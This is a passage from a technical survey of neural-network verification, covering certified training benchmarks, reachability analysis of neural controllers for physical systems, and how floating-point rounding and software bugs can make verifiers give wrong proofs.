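α · (verified loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input)

With α = 0.1, the loss in the running example is 0.1 × 1.50 + 0.9 × 0.39 ≈ 0.50. The best α can be very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tried weights from 0.0005 to 0.05 on the interval term of a similar loss, using TinyImageNet photographs. As α fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

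These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A verifier produces the certificates after training, and they are as sound as the verifier. Mixed training therefore relies on branch and bound to certify images for which interval bounds alone are too loose.

### What equal tuning showed

Each new training method was reported to beat its predecessors, but its developers had often tuned it more carefully than the older ones. In *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao and colleagues trained networks with the main methods in one software library and tuned the learning rate, schedule and other settings equally carefully for each. Nearly all methods did better than in their original publications, and the advantage of the recent ones shrank considerably. The table gives standard accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), followed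 by certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or a variant | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

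At the larger radius, all four certified accuracies lie within 0.16 percentage points of one another. The newer methods improved only standard accuracy there.

Comparing methods by a single pair of accuracies can be misleading, because each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the full range of trade-offs each method could reach. SABR and MTL-IBP did best on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the differences were small, and the two older methods, plain intervals and CROWN-IBP, had the highest certified accuracy among networks with high standard accuracy. CROWN-IBP had been badly undertuned, and with better tuning its standard accuracy at 2/255 rose by nearly six points over the best published result.

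Kaulen and colleagues also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test images used to report results. When they tuned on images held back from the training set instead, every method's trade-offs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 got worse, so published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

### Current certified accuracies

The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark built from six networks that Kaulen had trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report their accuracies on 10,000 test images each, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

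| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

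At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal network but may be more robust. If all its undecided images were robust, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the normal network. A faster verifier might determine which is more robust. At 8/255, a faster verifier could decide few additional images, since only about 1.3% are undecided.

Longer time limits take a lot of computation for the accuracy they add. For MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208 by lowering the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100, and the best trade-offs stayed the same.

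Two other methods from 2026 train a network to imitate an adversarially trained one, the "teacher". De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to produce values similar to the teacher's in its last hidden layer, while AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to match the teacher's class probabilities when under attack. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly above the benchmark's 35.49%. This difference is too small to mean much, because when De Palma repeated the training of CC-Dist six times at this radius, the 95% confidence interval for the mean certified accuracy was ±0.50 points. At 2/255, AD-CERT's 65.08% is below the benchmark's best.

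### Where the lost accuracy goes

Making a network certifiable still lowers its accuracy substantially at the larger radius. AD-CERT's teacher for 8/255 classified 73.55% of unaltered images correctly, and 41.99% under attack. The certifiable network, with the same architecture and training images, classified 53.69% and 36.69% correctly. However, the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

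This comparison suggests that most of the loss in accuracy is not due to the data or the architecture. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be well below 41.99%, but its standard accuracy shows what the same architecture can learn from the same images.

At small radii, the bounds used in training cause part of the loss of accuracy. In the CTBENCH results for 2/255, replacing pure interval training with MTL-IBP raised standard accuracy by more than eleven points and certified accuracy by more than eight. Interval training had therefore reduced standard accuracy more than certification required. At 8/255, the same change raised standard accuracy by almost six points but left certified accuracy nearly unchanged.

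More training data also helps, at least for networks designed to limit how quickly the output can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to the certified accuracy of such networks. Computer-generated images added up to 8%. But if every doubling brings the same gain, each gain requires adding twice as many images as the one before.

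The type of network may matter most at large radii. SortNet, which limits its output's rate of change and does not use ReLUs, reached 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% standard accuracy at 8/255. No ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues certified more than 35.84%. At 2/255, SortNet certifies only 56.94%, about eight points less than AD-CERT. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2019 that ReLU networks with accurate interval bounds exist for any continuous function, so such a limit would have to come from network size or training.

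## How are networks that control physical systems verified?

A neural network controller takes the state of a physical system, such as a vehicle's position and speed, and outputs an action. Calling such a network safe may mean that it gives the right output for every state in a region, that an error in the sensor readings cannot change its action, or that the system stays safe while the network controls it over many steps. Bounds on the network are enough to check the first two properties. To check the third, a verifier also needs equations for the physical system, and its proof applies to the real system only to the extent that those equations are accurate.

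### One decision over a region of states

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Its original design looks up advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Engineers trained 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each as a compact replacement, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

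One of Katz and colleagues' ten properties is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so a verifier has to show that at every point of this region, at least one of the four turns scores lower than "clear of conflict". That turn may be to the left in one part of the region and to the right in another, so the verifier may have to split the region even if its bounds are exact. The regions in these properties span wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, which makes them much larger than the usual ball around a single image.

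Within a year of Reluplex, ReluVal and then Neurify verified these networks far faster. The benchmark is still part of the annual competition, where Ladner and colleagues count 186 tasks: four properties on all 45 networks, and six more on one network each. They recall that the original running times ranged from seconds to days and that some tasks never finished. In 2026, the organisers gave each verifier 116 seconds per task to keep the whole benchmark within six hours, so the limit does not show how long current verifiers need.

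### Choosing an action when the sensors may be wrong

If each sensor reading is off by at most ε, the true state lies in an L∞ ball around the measured one. A verifier can then treat the chosen action like the correct class of an image and check its margin over every other action. If all the margins are positive on the ball, the sensor error can't have changed the action. But a moving vehicle still has to choose an action when this check fails.

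Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the bounds to choose the action. Their controller is a deep Q-network, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action. Such a controller normally takes the action with the highest estimate at the measured state, but theirs computes a lower bound on each estimate over the whole ball and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

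For example, suppose that a vehicle measures a distance of d = 2 to an obstacle, with an error of up to 1, and that the network's estimates are

continue: 5 − 3·ReLU(3 − d)
brake: 1

At the measured distance, continuing is worth 2 and braking is worth 1, so an ordinary controller continues. But the true distance may be 1, where continuing is worth −1. The lower bounds are therefore −1 for continuing and 1 for braking, and the vehicle brakes.

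The controller has to repeat this calculation for every decision, so it needs a fast method such as linear bound propagation. With exact bounds, it would never choose an action that is worse than some other action at every possible true state, but with loose bounds it might. The guarantee also covers only the network's estimates of the rewards, which may differ from the actual rewards. In simulations of avoiding pedestrians and in a classic control task, Lütjens and colleagues found that the method made the controller more robust to noise and deliberate attacks.

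### Following the loop through time

Once a network controls a system, each action affects the next state, which in turn becomes the network's next input. Most models assume that the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action constant in between. To follow this loop, a verifier starts with a set that contains every possible initial state and repeats these steps:

1. Bound the network's output over the current set.
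2. Compute a set that contains every state the system can reach by the next reading under those actions.
3. Check that neither this set nor any state on the way to it is unsafe.
4. Make this set the current one.

Each set is an outer approximation of the reachable set, so it contains every state the system can be in at that time and possibly others. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe over the period that the calculation covers. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach that state.

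A system with a single state variable shows how errors build up. Let the next state be x + u, where the controller computes u = −0.5x. The state then halves at every step, so if x starts in [−1, 1], it lies within about ±0.03 after five steps. Interval arithmetic, however, finds that u lies in [−0.5, 0.5] and adds this range to that of x. This gives [−1.5, 1.5], because the intervals don't record that u is negative whenever x is positive. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5.

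Methods that track how u depends on x give tighter bounds, but they still have to approximate the network. Suppose the controller computes −0.5x with two ReLUs, as ½ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(x). On [−1, 1], DeepZ's zonotopes give u = −0.5x plus an error of at most 0.25 in either direction. The next state, x + u, is 0.5x plus that error, so it lies in [−0.75, 0.75].

| Steps | True range | Zonotopes | Intervals |
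|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.75 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.56 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.13 | ±0.42 | ±3.4 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±0.24 | ±7.6 |

The zonotope bound is almost eight times too wide after five steps, but it still shrinks, because the controller corrects errors faster than the relaxation adds them. (With optimised slopes, as in α-CROWN, the bound for the first step would be exact.) When the bounds grow instead, a wider set makes more neurons unstable and loosens every relaxation, so the next set grows even faster.

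With two or more state variables, the shape of the sets also matters. Suppose the system rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step. The true set keeps its size, but if each step starts from an upright box drawn around the previous result, the box doubles in width every two steps, as intervals did in the deep network that repeated sums and differences. For reachable sets, this growth is called the wrapping effect.

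Akinwande and colleagues distinguish two ways of running the calculation. Concrete reachability replaces the set of possible states with a box after every step, which discards all dependencies between variables and between time steps. Symbolic reachability treats the loop as one long network, with a copy of the controller and the system's equations for each step, and bounds each later state with linear functions of the initial state. This requires a concrete pass first, because the relaxations at each step depend on the range of states there. A verifier can save time by using concrete reachability for most steps and symbolic reachability only where a check fails.

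### Sets that keep the dependence

Star sets are one alternative to boxes. A star is the set of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where c is a centre, the v's are fixed vectors, and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. In a zonotope, by contrast, each coefficient ranges independently over [−1, 1]. Applying an affine layer to a star only requires transforming c and the v's.

At an unstable ReLU, a verifier can split a star into an active and an inactive case by adding the inequality z ≥ 0 to one copy and z ≤ 0 to the other. In the example above, this gives one star for positive x and one for negative x. Neither needs another split because x keeps its sign, so two stars give the true range after any number of steps. But in general, each unstable neuron can double the number of stars. The verifier can instead keep a single star and add the three sides of the triangle relaxation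 as inequalities.

The best-known tool of this kind is NNV, from Vanderbilt University. According to Ladner and colleagues, it starts with approximate star sets and switches to exact ones only if the approximation is too loose. If a property fails, the exact analysis can return the complete set of inputs that violate it.

Stars suit ReLU networks, but physical systems usually follow nonlinear differential equations, for which many tools use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial together with an interval that contains its error. On [−1, 1], for instance, x − x³/6 approximates sin x with an error of at most 0.0083. If the equations contain sin x − x, the linear terms cancel and the result lies within ±0.175, whereas interval arithmetic would give ±1.84.

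Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan developed Sherlock to combine the controller with such a model. Sherlock fits a polynomial to the network's outputs over the current set and bounds the largest difference between the two, which gives a Taylor model of the network as well. CROWN-Reach, from the α,β-CROWN team, inserts CROWN's linear bounds on the network into the Taylor model of the physical system.

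CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes for both parts. Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the noise symbols, so they can describe curved sets. For example, the points (η, η²) with η in [−1, 1] form an arc of a parabola, which an ordinary zonotope can only enclose in a larger region with straight sides.

### Measured results in 2026

The ARCH workshop on continuous and hybrid systems compares tools for such loops every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same server. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove a property in nine of the tasks.

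| System | State variables | Time covered (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s (30) | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s (50) | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s (20) | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
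| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s (500) | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | no proof | no proof | no proof |

Training affects how hard a controller is to verify as much as it does for image classifiers. Both navigation controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach had to divide the set of initial states into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and only 25 for the robust one.

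CROWN-Reach also handled the quadrotor by splitting, using 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only for initial ranges a hundredth as wide. CORA proved the cart-and-pole property for initial ranges 40% as wide as required, in 227 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this system is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the overestimate can grow over hundreds of steps.

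Nobody has yet verified the docking benchmark in full. The spacecraft must stay within a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear condition. The spacecraft can also start close to the limit. In the worst case, its initial speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so even a small overestimate makes the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded when the maximum size of each component of the initial velocity was halved.

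Progress has been slower than in image verification. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools and the same 12 benchmarks. The four tools that returned in 2026 proved and disproved essentially the same properties as before, and the main change was that JuliaReach was faster. No controller in the suite has more than about a thousand neurons.

One benchmark puts VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu, in a control loop. Every second, VerticalCAS advises a pilot whether to climb or descend, using one of nine networks depending on the previous advice. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder, already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. At each step, CROWN-Reach also checks that the same advice has the best score for every state in the current set, which is another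 instance of the margin problem.

If the pilot always accelerates by the middle of the allowed values, the property holds for initial descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and fails for 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always makes the worst allowed choice, it also fails for 22.5. These failures do not necessarily mean that the networks gave bad advice. The benchmark limits acceleration to a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. Even with the strongest allowed upward acceleration from the start, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and initially descends at 25.5 feet per second comes within 99.5 feet of the intruder's altitude after two seconds.

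### Small differences in timing

Whether a property holds can depend on how the model treats time. One benchmark is an inverted pendulum whose angle must lie between 0 and 1 radian from half a second to one second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool in the comparison, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously. Under this assumption, the pendulum fails to get into the safe range in time, and immrax found a run that violates the property. (For attitude control, the competition report contradicts itself: its table lists the property as disproved by immrax, while the text says that immrax verified it.)

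The pendulum also violates the property in a third version, which approximates the differential equation in small time steps using forward Euler integration. Each step computes the next state as x + f(x)·Δt, where x is the current state, f(x) is its rate of change and Δt is the length of the step. A proof for one version therefore doesn't carry over to another, even with the same network and weights.

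### Branch and bound on the whole loop

Akinwande and colleagues use the forward Euler versions of these benchmarks. In September 2026, they introduced CLIPPER, a verifier that applies branch and bound to the controller and the physical system together. For each nonlinear term in the system's equations, CLIPPER starts with upper and lower bounds at the points of a grid. It then places one linear function above all the upper bounds and one below all the lower bounds, and optimises their slopes as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. CLIPPER can then treat the equations like another network layer and propagate linear bounds through the entire loop.

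If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron, the set of initial states, or the set of states at some later step. Splitting at a later step tightens the relaxations from that point on. With the same number of splits, it made the volume of the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states did.

The table shows the time needed to prove each of the eight properties that hold in the discretised benchmarks. Akinwande and colleagues ran both tools on one workstation, so the times are not comparable with those from the competition.

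| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Oscillating cart (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no proof |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |
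| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties and CORA five. CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation tasks, where the vehicle's heading changes. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the wrapping effect is the reason, because CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes. OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, older verifiers that encode the whole loop as a MIP, could handle only ReLU controllers. On the unicycle, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify took 16,348.

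On these benchmarks, CLIPPER never split a neuron. Only 7 of the unicycle controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass, and most of the overestimate came from the equations of motion. Better bounds for the network alone would therefore help little with such small controllers.

The balance may be different for controllers that work from camera images. Cai, Fan and Bak studied a controller that brakes for a stopped obstacle. A second network generates the camera image from the distance and four random variables. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Their verifier could analyse at most three control steps at once, and 3,868 cells remained undecided. Akinwande and colleagues point out that some of these cells need no network analysis. The controller can only brake, and drag slows the modelled car anyway, so a car that would stop in time without braking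 is safe whatever the network does.

### Proofs for unlimited time

Reachability analysis covers only as many steps as the verifier computes. To cover unlimited time, one can look for a set that the system never leaves once inside it. In the earlier example, zonotopes showed that every state in [−1, 1] leads to a state within ±0.75 one step later. That state is also in [−1, 1], so the same argument applies to every later step. The interval bound of ±1.5 is too loose for this argument.

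A safety certificate describes such a set by a function B, which is zero or negative on the set and positive elsewhere. It has to satisfy two conditions for every state x with B(x) ≤ 0:

- x is a safe state.
- B(next(x)) ≤ 0, where next(x) is the state one step later.

A Lyapunov function V proves more, namely that the system settles at a target state, here 0. It must satisfy

V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x
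V(next(x)) < V(x) for every x ≠ 0 with V(x) ≤ c

A system that starts where V is at most c stays in that region, because V falls at every step. If V is also continuous and the region is closed and bounded, the state approaches 0. In the example, V(x) = |x| works for every c, because each step halves |x|.

Both kinds of function can be neural networks. The decrease V(x) − V(next(x)) is then the output of a larger network that contains the controller, a model of the physical system and two copies of V. Proving stability becomes a minimisation problem like the one for margins, with a single time step but a much larger input region. Finding a suitable V is a separate problem, and failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unstable.

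Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, solved both problems with mixed-integer programming. They used piecewise linear networks for the controller, V and the system's dynamics, so the solver could find the smallest decrease in V exactly. If the solver found a state where V did not fall, they trained the networks on that state and ran the solver again, until no violation remained. They demonstrated the method on an inverted pendulum and on simulated quadrotors.

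In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the solver with linear bound propagation and branch and bound on a GPU. During training, they used fast attacks to find violations, and ran the verifier only at the end. They also required V to decrease only inside the region they wanted to certify, rather than throughout a larger box, which let them certify larger regions. They proved stability even for controllers that receive only some of the state variables and rely on a second network to estimate the rest.

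Approximate bounds can fail near the target state. V(x) − V(next(x)) is zero at the target and tiny nearby, so even a small relaxation error can make its lower bound negative. A verifier can avoid this by excluding a small region around the target, but it then proves only that the system reaches that region and stays close to it.

The 2026 verification competition included both kinds of certificate. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, Ladner and colleagues describe 80 tasks, each covering a ring of states where V lies between two values. The time limit for all 80 was about 0.6 hours, an average of 27 seconds each. The cersyve benchmark of safety certificates tests both conditions on B over the entire range of states. Its control tasks have two to six state variables.

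## Can the verifier's own answer be trusted?

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. The deployed network and the verifier are both programs that round almost every number they compute, and both can also contain bugs.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision keeps about seven decimal digits and double precision about sixteen. The computer rounds the result of each operation to a number it can store, so the order of operations can change the final result.

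To see this, imagine a computer that keeps only three significant digits, and let it add 100, 0.4 and −100:

(100 + 0.4) − 100 = 100 − 100 = 0
(100 − 100) + 0.4 = 0 + 0.4 = 0.4

In the first line, 100.4 needs four digits, so the computer rounds it to 100 and loses the 0.4. If a network's margin is this sum minus 0.2, the computed margin is −0.2 in the first order and 0.2 in the second. The true margin is 0.2, so a proof of robustness that is correct for the real-number network would be wrong for a program that adds in the first order.

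Real formats behave the same way with larger numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 0 in double precision when computed from left to right and 1 when the two large numbers cancel first. The result can also depend on the precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

The people who run a network often don't control the order in which it adds numbers. That order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images in a batch. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many cores and may combine the partial sums in a different order from one run to the next.

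In most networks these rounding errors are tiny. Near 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the errors are far too small to erase the running example's margin of 0.75. Rounding can change a decision only if the margin is close to zero or the network amplifies the error.

### Solver tolerances

Linear-programming and mixed-integer solvers usually work in floating point as well, so they can't enforce constraints exactly. They accept a solution if it violates no constraint by more than a small tolerance. A mixed-integer solver also accepts a variable as an integer if its value is close enough to a whole number.

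Suppose the solver's integrality tolerance is 10⁻⁵. In the MIP encoding of a ReLU, an inactive neuron has a = 0, so the constraint h ≤ u·a should force its output to be 0. But the solver also accepts a = 0.00001. The neuron can then output 0.00002 if u = 2, which hardly matters, but it can output 10 if the bounds are as loose as ±1,000,000.

An error that enlarges the set of solutions can only lower the computed margin. At worst, the solver returns a false counterexample, which the verifier can detect by running the network on that input.

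Errors in the other direction produce false proofs. A solver may drop a case because it computes a bound of +10⁻⁹ when the correct bound is −10⁻⁹. Rounding may also make the interval [l, u] slightly too narrow, which invalidates the proof. A mixed-integer solver normally stops once its best solution and its proven bound are close enough. If the best solution has a margin of 0.00003 and the proven bound is −0.00002, a verifier that uses the margin instead of the bound will report a false proof.

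Jia and Rinard (2020) note in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that other researchers had already seen occasional wrong results from Reluplex and MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. On some pruned networks, MIPVerify had returned "not a number" instead of a bound.

### Wrong proofs on ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard then looked for wrong proofs systematically. They trained two small classifiers, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, and chose 32 test images for each that MIPVerify had certified. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just certify it, and searched the perturbation set for an input that the network misclassified when run.

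They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution, all available in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Of the 320 combinations of image and program, 82 had an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out, 16 for the digit classifier and 66 for the photograph classifier. The most vulnerable program, with 32 wrong certificates out of 64, used Winograd convolution, which runs faster but makes larger rounding errors.

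These images were borderline by design, so the figures don't show how often a certificate for an ordinary image is wrong. A loose relaxation also gives some accidental protection against wrong certificates. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the borderline ones, because its bounds were too weak. Jia and Rinard could still get a wrong result from CROWN when they chose the network's weights themselves.

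In 2021, Zombori and colleagues also built special networks, theirs designed to exploit numerical errors inside the solver. According to Szász and colleagues, this attack works only on verifiers that use an optimisation solver of this kind, not on those based purely on bound propagation.

### Outward rounding

A verifier can protect its calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On the three-digit computer, 100 + 0.4 then gives the interval [100, 101], and subtracting 100 leaves [0, 1]. This interval contains both the true result, 0.4, and the rounded result, 0. DeepZ and DeepPoly use such a method, which takes some extra computation and makes the bounds slightly wider.

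However, the interval depends on the order in which the verifier adds. If it cancels the two hundreds first, it doesn't need to round and gets [0.4, 0.4]. This interval correctly bounds the true sum, but a program that adds in the other order outputs 0, which lies outside it.

Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen with interval arithmetic and with the zonotopes of DeepZ, and that sorting the numbers by size doesn't prevent it. An interval calculation is safe for a program if it uses the same order, precision and rounding rules as that program. If the program's order varies, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

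Researchers tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on digit classifiers altered to behave differently in different computing environments. One of these networks, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten but 0.11% one at a time. Every verifier caught the easiest alteration but missed the one that depended on precision and the hardest of those that depended on order.

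The result matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to decide whether to use it. It is weaker evidence about networks that nobody has tampered with. Even the hardest altered network behaved normally in all eight environments in which Szász and colleagues ran it.

### A safety margin, exact arithmetic or whole numbers

Another remedy is to require the margin to exceed some positive number δ instead of zero. This works if δ is at least as large as the total rounding error in the running program. Adding n numbers in single precision, in any order, causes an error of at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, that is 0.0006. The next layer can multiply the error by the absolute values of its weights, so the limit grows with depth much as interval bounds do.

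If δ = 0.001 were enough for the running example, the largest certifiable radius would fall only from 1.375 to 1.3745. But Jia and Rinard warn against guessing δ, or verifying ε = 0.1 and then claiming 0.09999. Such a margin guarantees nothing without a proven limit on the error, because a network's scores and rounding errors can both be scaled up by any factor.

A verifier could instead model the deployed network's arithmetic operation by operation. SMT solvers can represent floating-point numbers exactly, but this is so slow that the SMT-based network verifiers Jia and Rinard surveyed all used inexact arithmetic. Solving the MIP with exact fractions is similarly slow, and the result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of provided. Any proof about one particular program must also be repeated when a new library version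 or processor changes the order of the calculations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certification for the arithmetic that computers actually perform, starting from limits on how quickly a network's output can change.

Quantised networks avoid much of the problem because their weights and neuron outputs can take only certain evenly spaced values. If both are multiples of 0.1, all products and sums of products are multiples of 0.01. As long as the computer's error stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 restores the exact result, whatever the order of addition. However, quantisation may make the network less accurate, and the certificate applies only to the quantised version. In 2020, Jia and Rinard found that there had been much less research on training and verifying quantised networks than ordinary ones.

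### Bugs and benchmarks with known answers

A mistake in the verifier's code can produce a wrong answer even if the arithmetic is exact. A false proof may go unnoticed if no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every task in a benchmark of Vision Transformers, a type of image network based on attention. No other tool found a counterexample, and the organisers discovered only later that the proofs were unsound.

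Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *SoundnessBench* to expose such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the chosen inputs that strong attacks failed to find, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 tasks with a hidden counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof for any of them has a bug. The benchmark also contains ordinary tasks, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

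| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | average pooling | 7 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | average pooling | 4 of 20 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 of 18 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision Transformer | 19 of 20 |

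PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, though neither supported the Vision Transformers. No tool failed on the fully connected networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. An average-pooling layer slides a window across the image and outputs the mean of each window. Both tools computed their bounds with auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. When it moved by a different distance, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause remains unknown.

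The annual competition has since added tasks from SoundnessBench, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into ReLU networks, much as the NP-completeness argument in the first section does. A conventional logic solver can separately determine whether each puzzle has a solution, so the correct answer is known even when no counterexample exists.

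A developer can also test a verifier's intermediate bounds. If the verifier computes a range of [0, 2] for a neuron and some allowed input makes the neuron output 2.1, the bound is wrong, even if the final answer is right. Ladner and colleagues report that ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, checks its bounds this way against sample runs of the network.

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing because a guess gains points on average only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. But the organisers can penalise a false proof only if they have a valid counterexample. If nobody finds one, the false proof earns 10 points.

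### When is a counterexample valid?

Rounding also affects how counterexamples are checked. A tool may return an input that lies just outside the perturbation set, or one whose margin is slightly negative in the tool's arithmetic but slightly positive in the organisers'. Earlier competitions allowed for this by letting counterexamples violate the constraints within a small tolerance.

This rule could force the organisers to accept two contradictory answers. In the running example with ε = 1.37496, the smallest margin is 0.00008, so the network is robust. But if inputs may exceed their limits by 10⁻⁴, the input (1.37506, 0) is also allowed, and its margin is −0.00012. One tool could therefore prove the property while another refutes it.

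Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has had to satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150.
- If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.
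- Otherwise, the answer is wrong.

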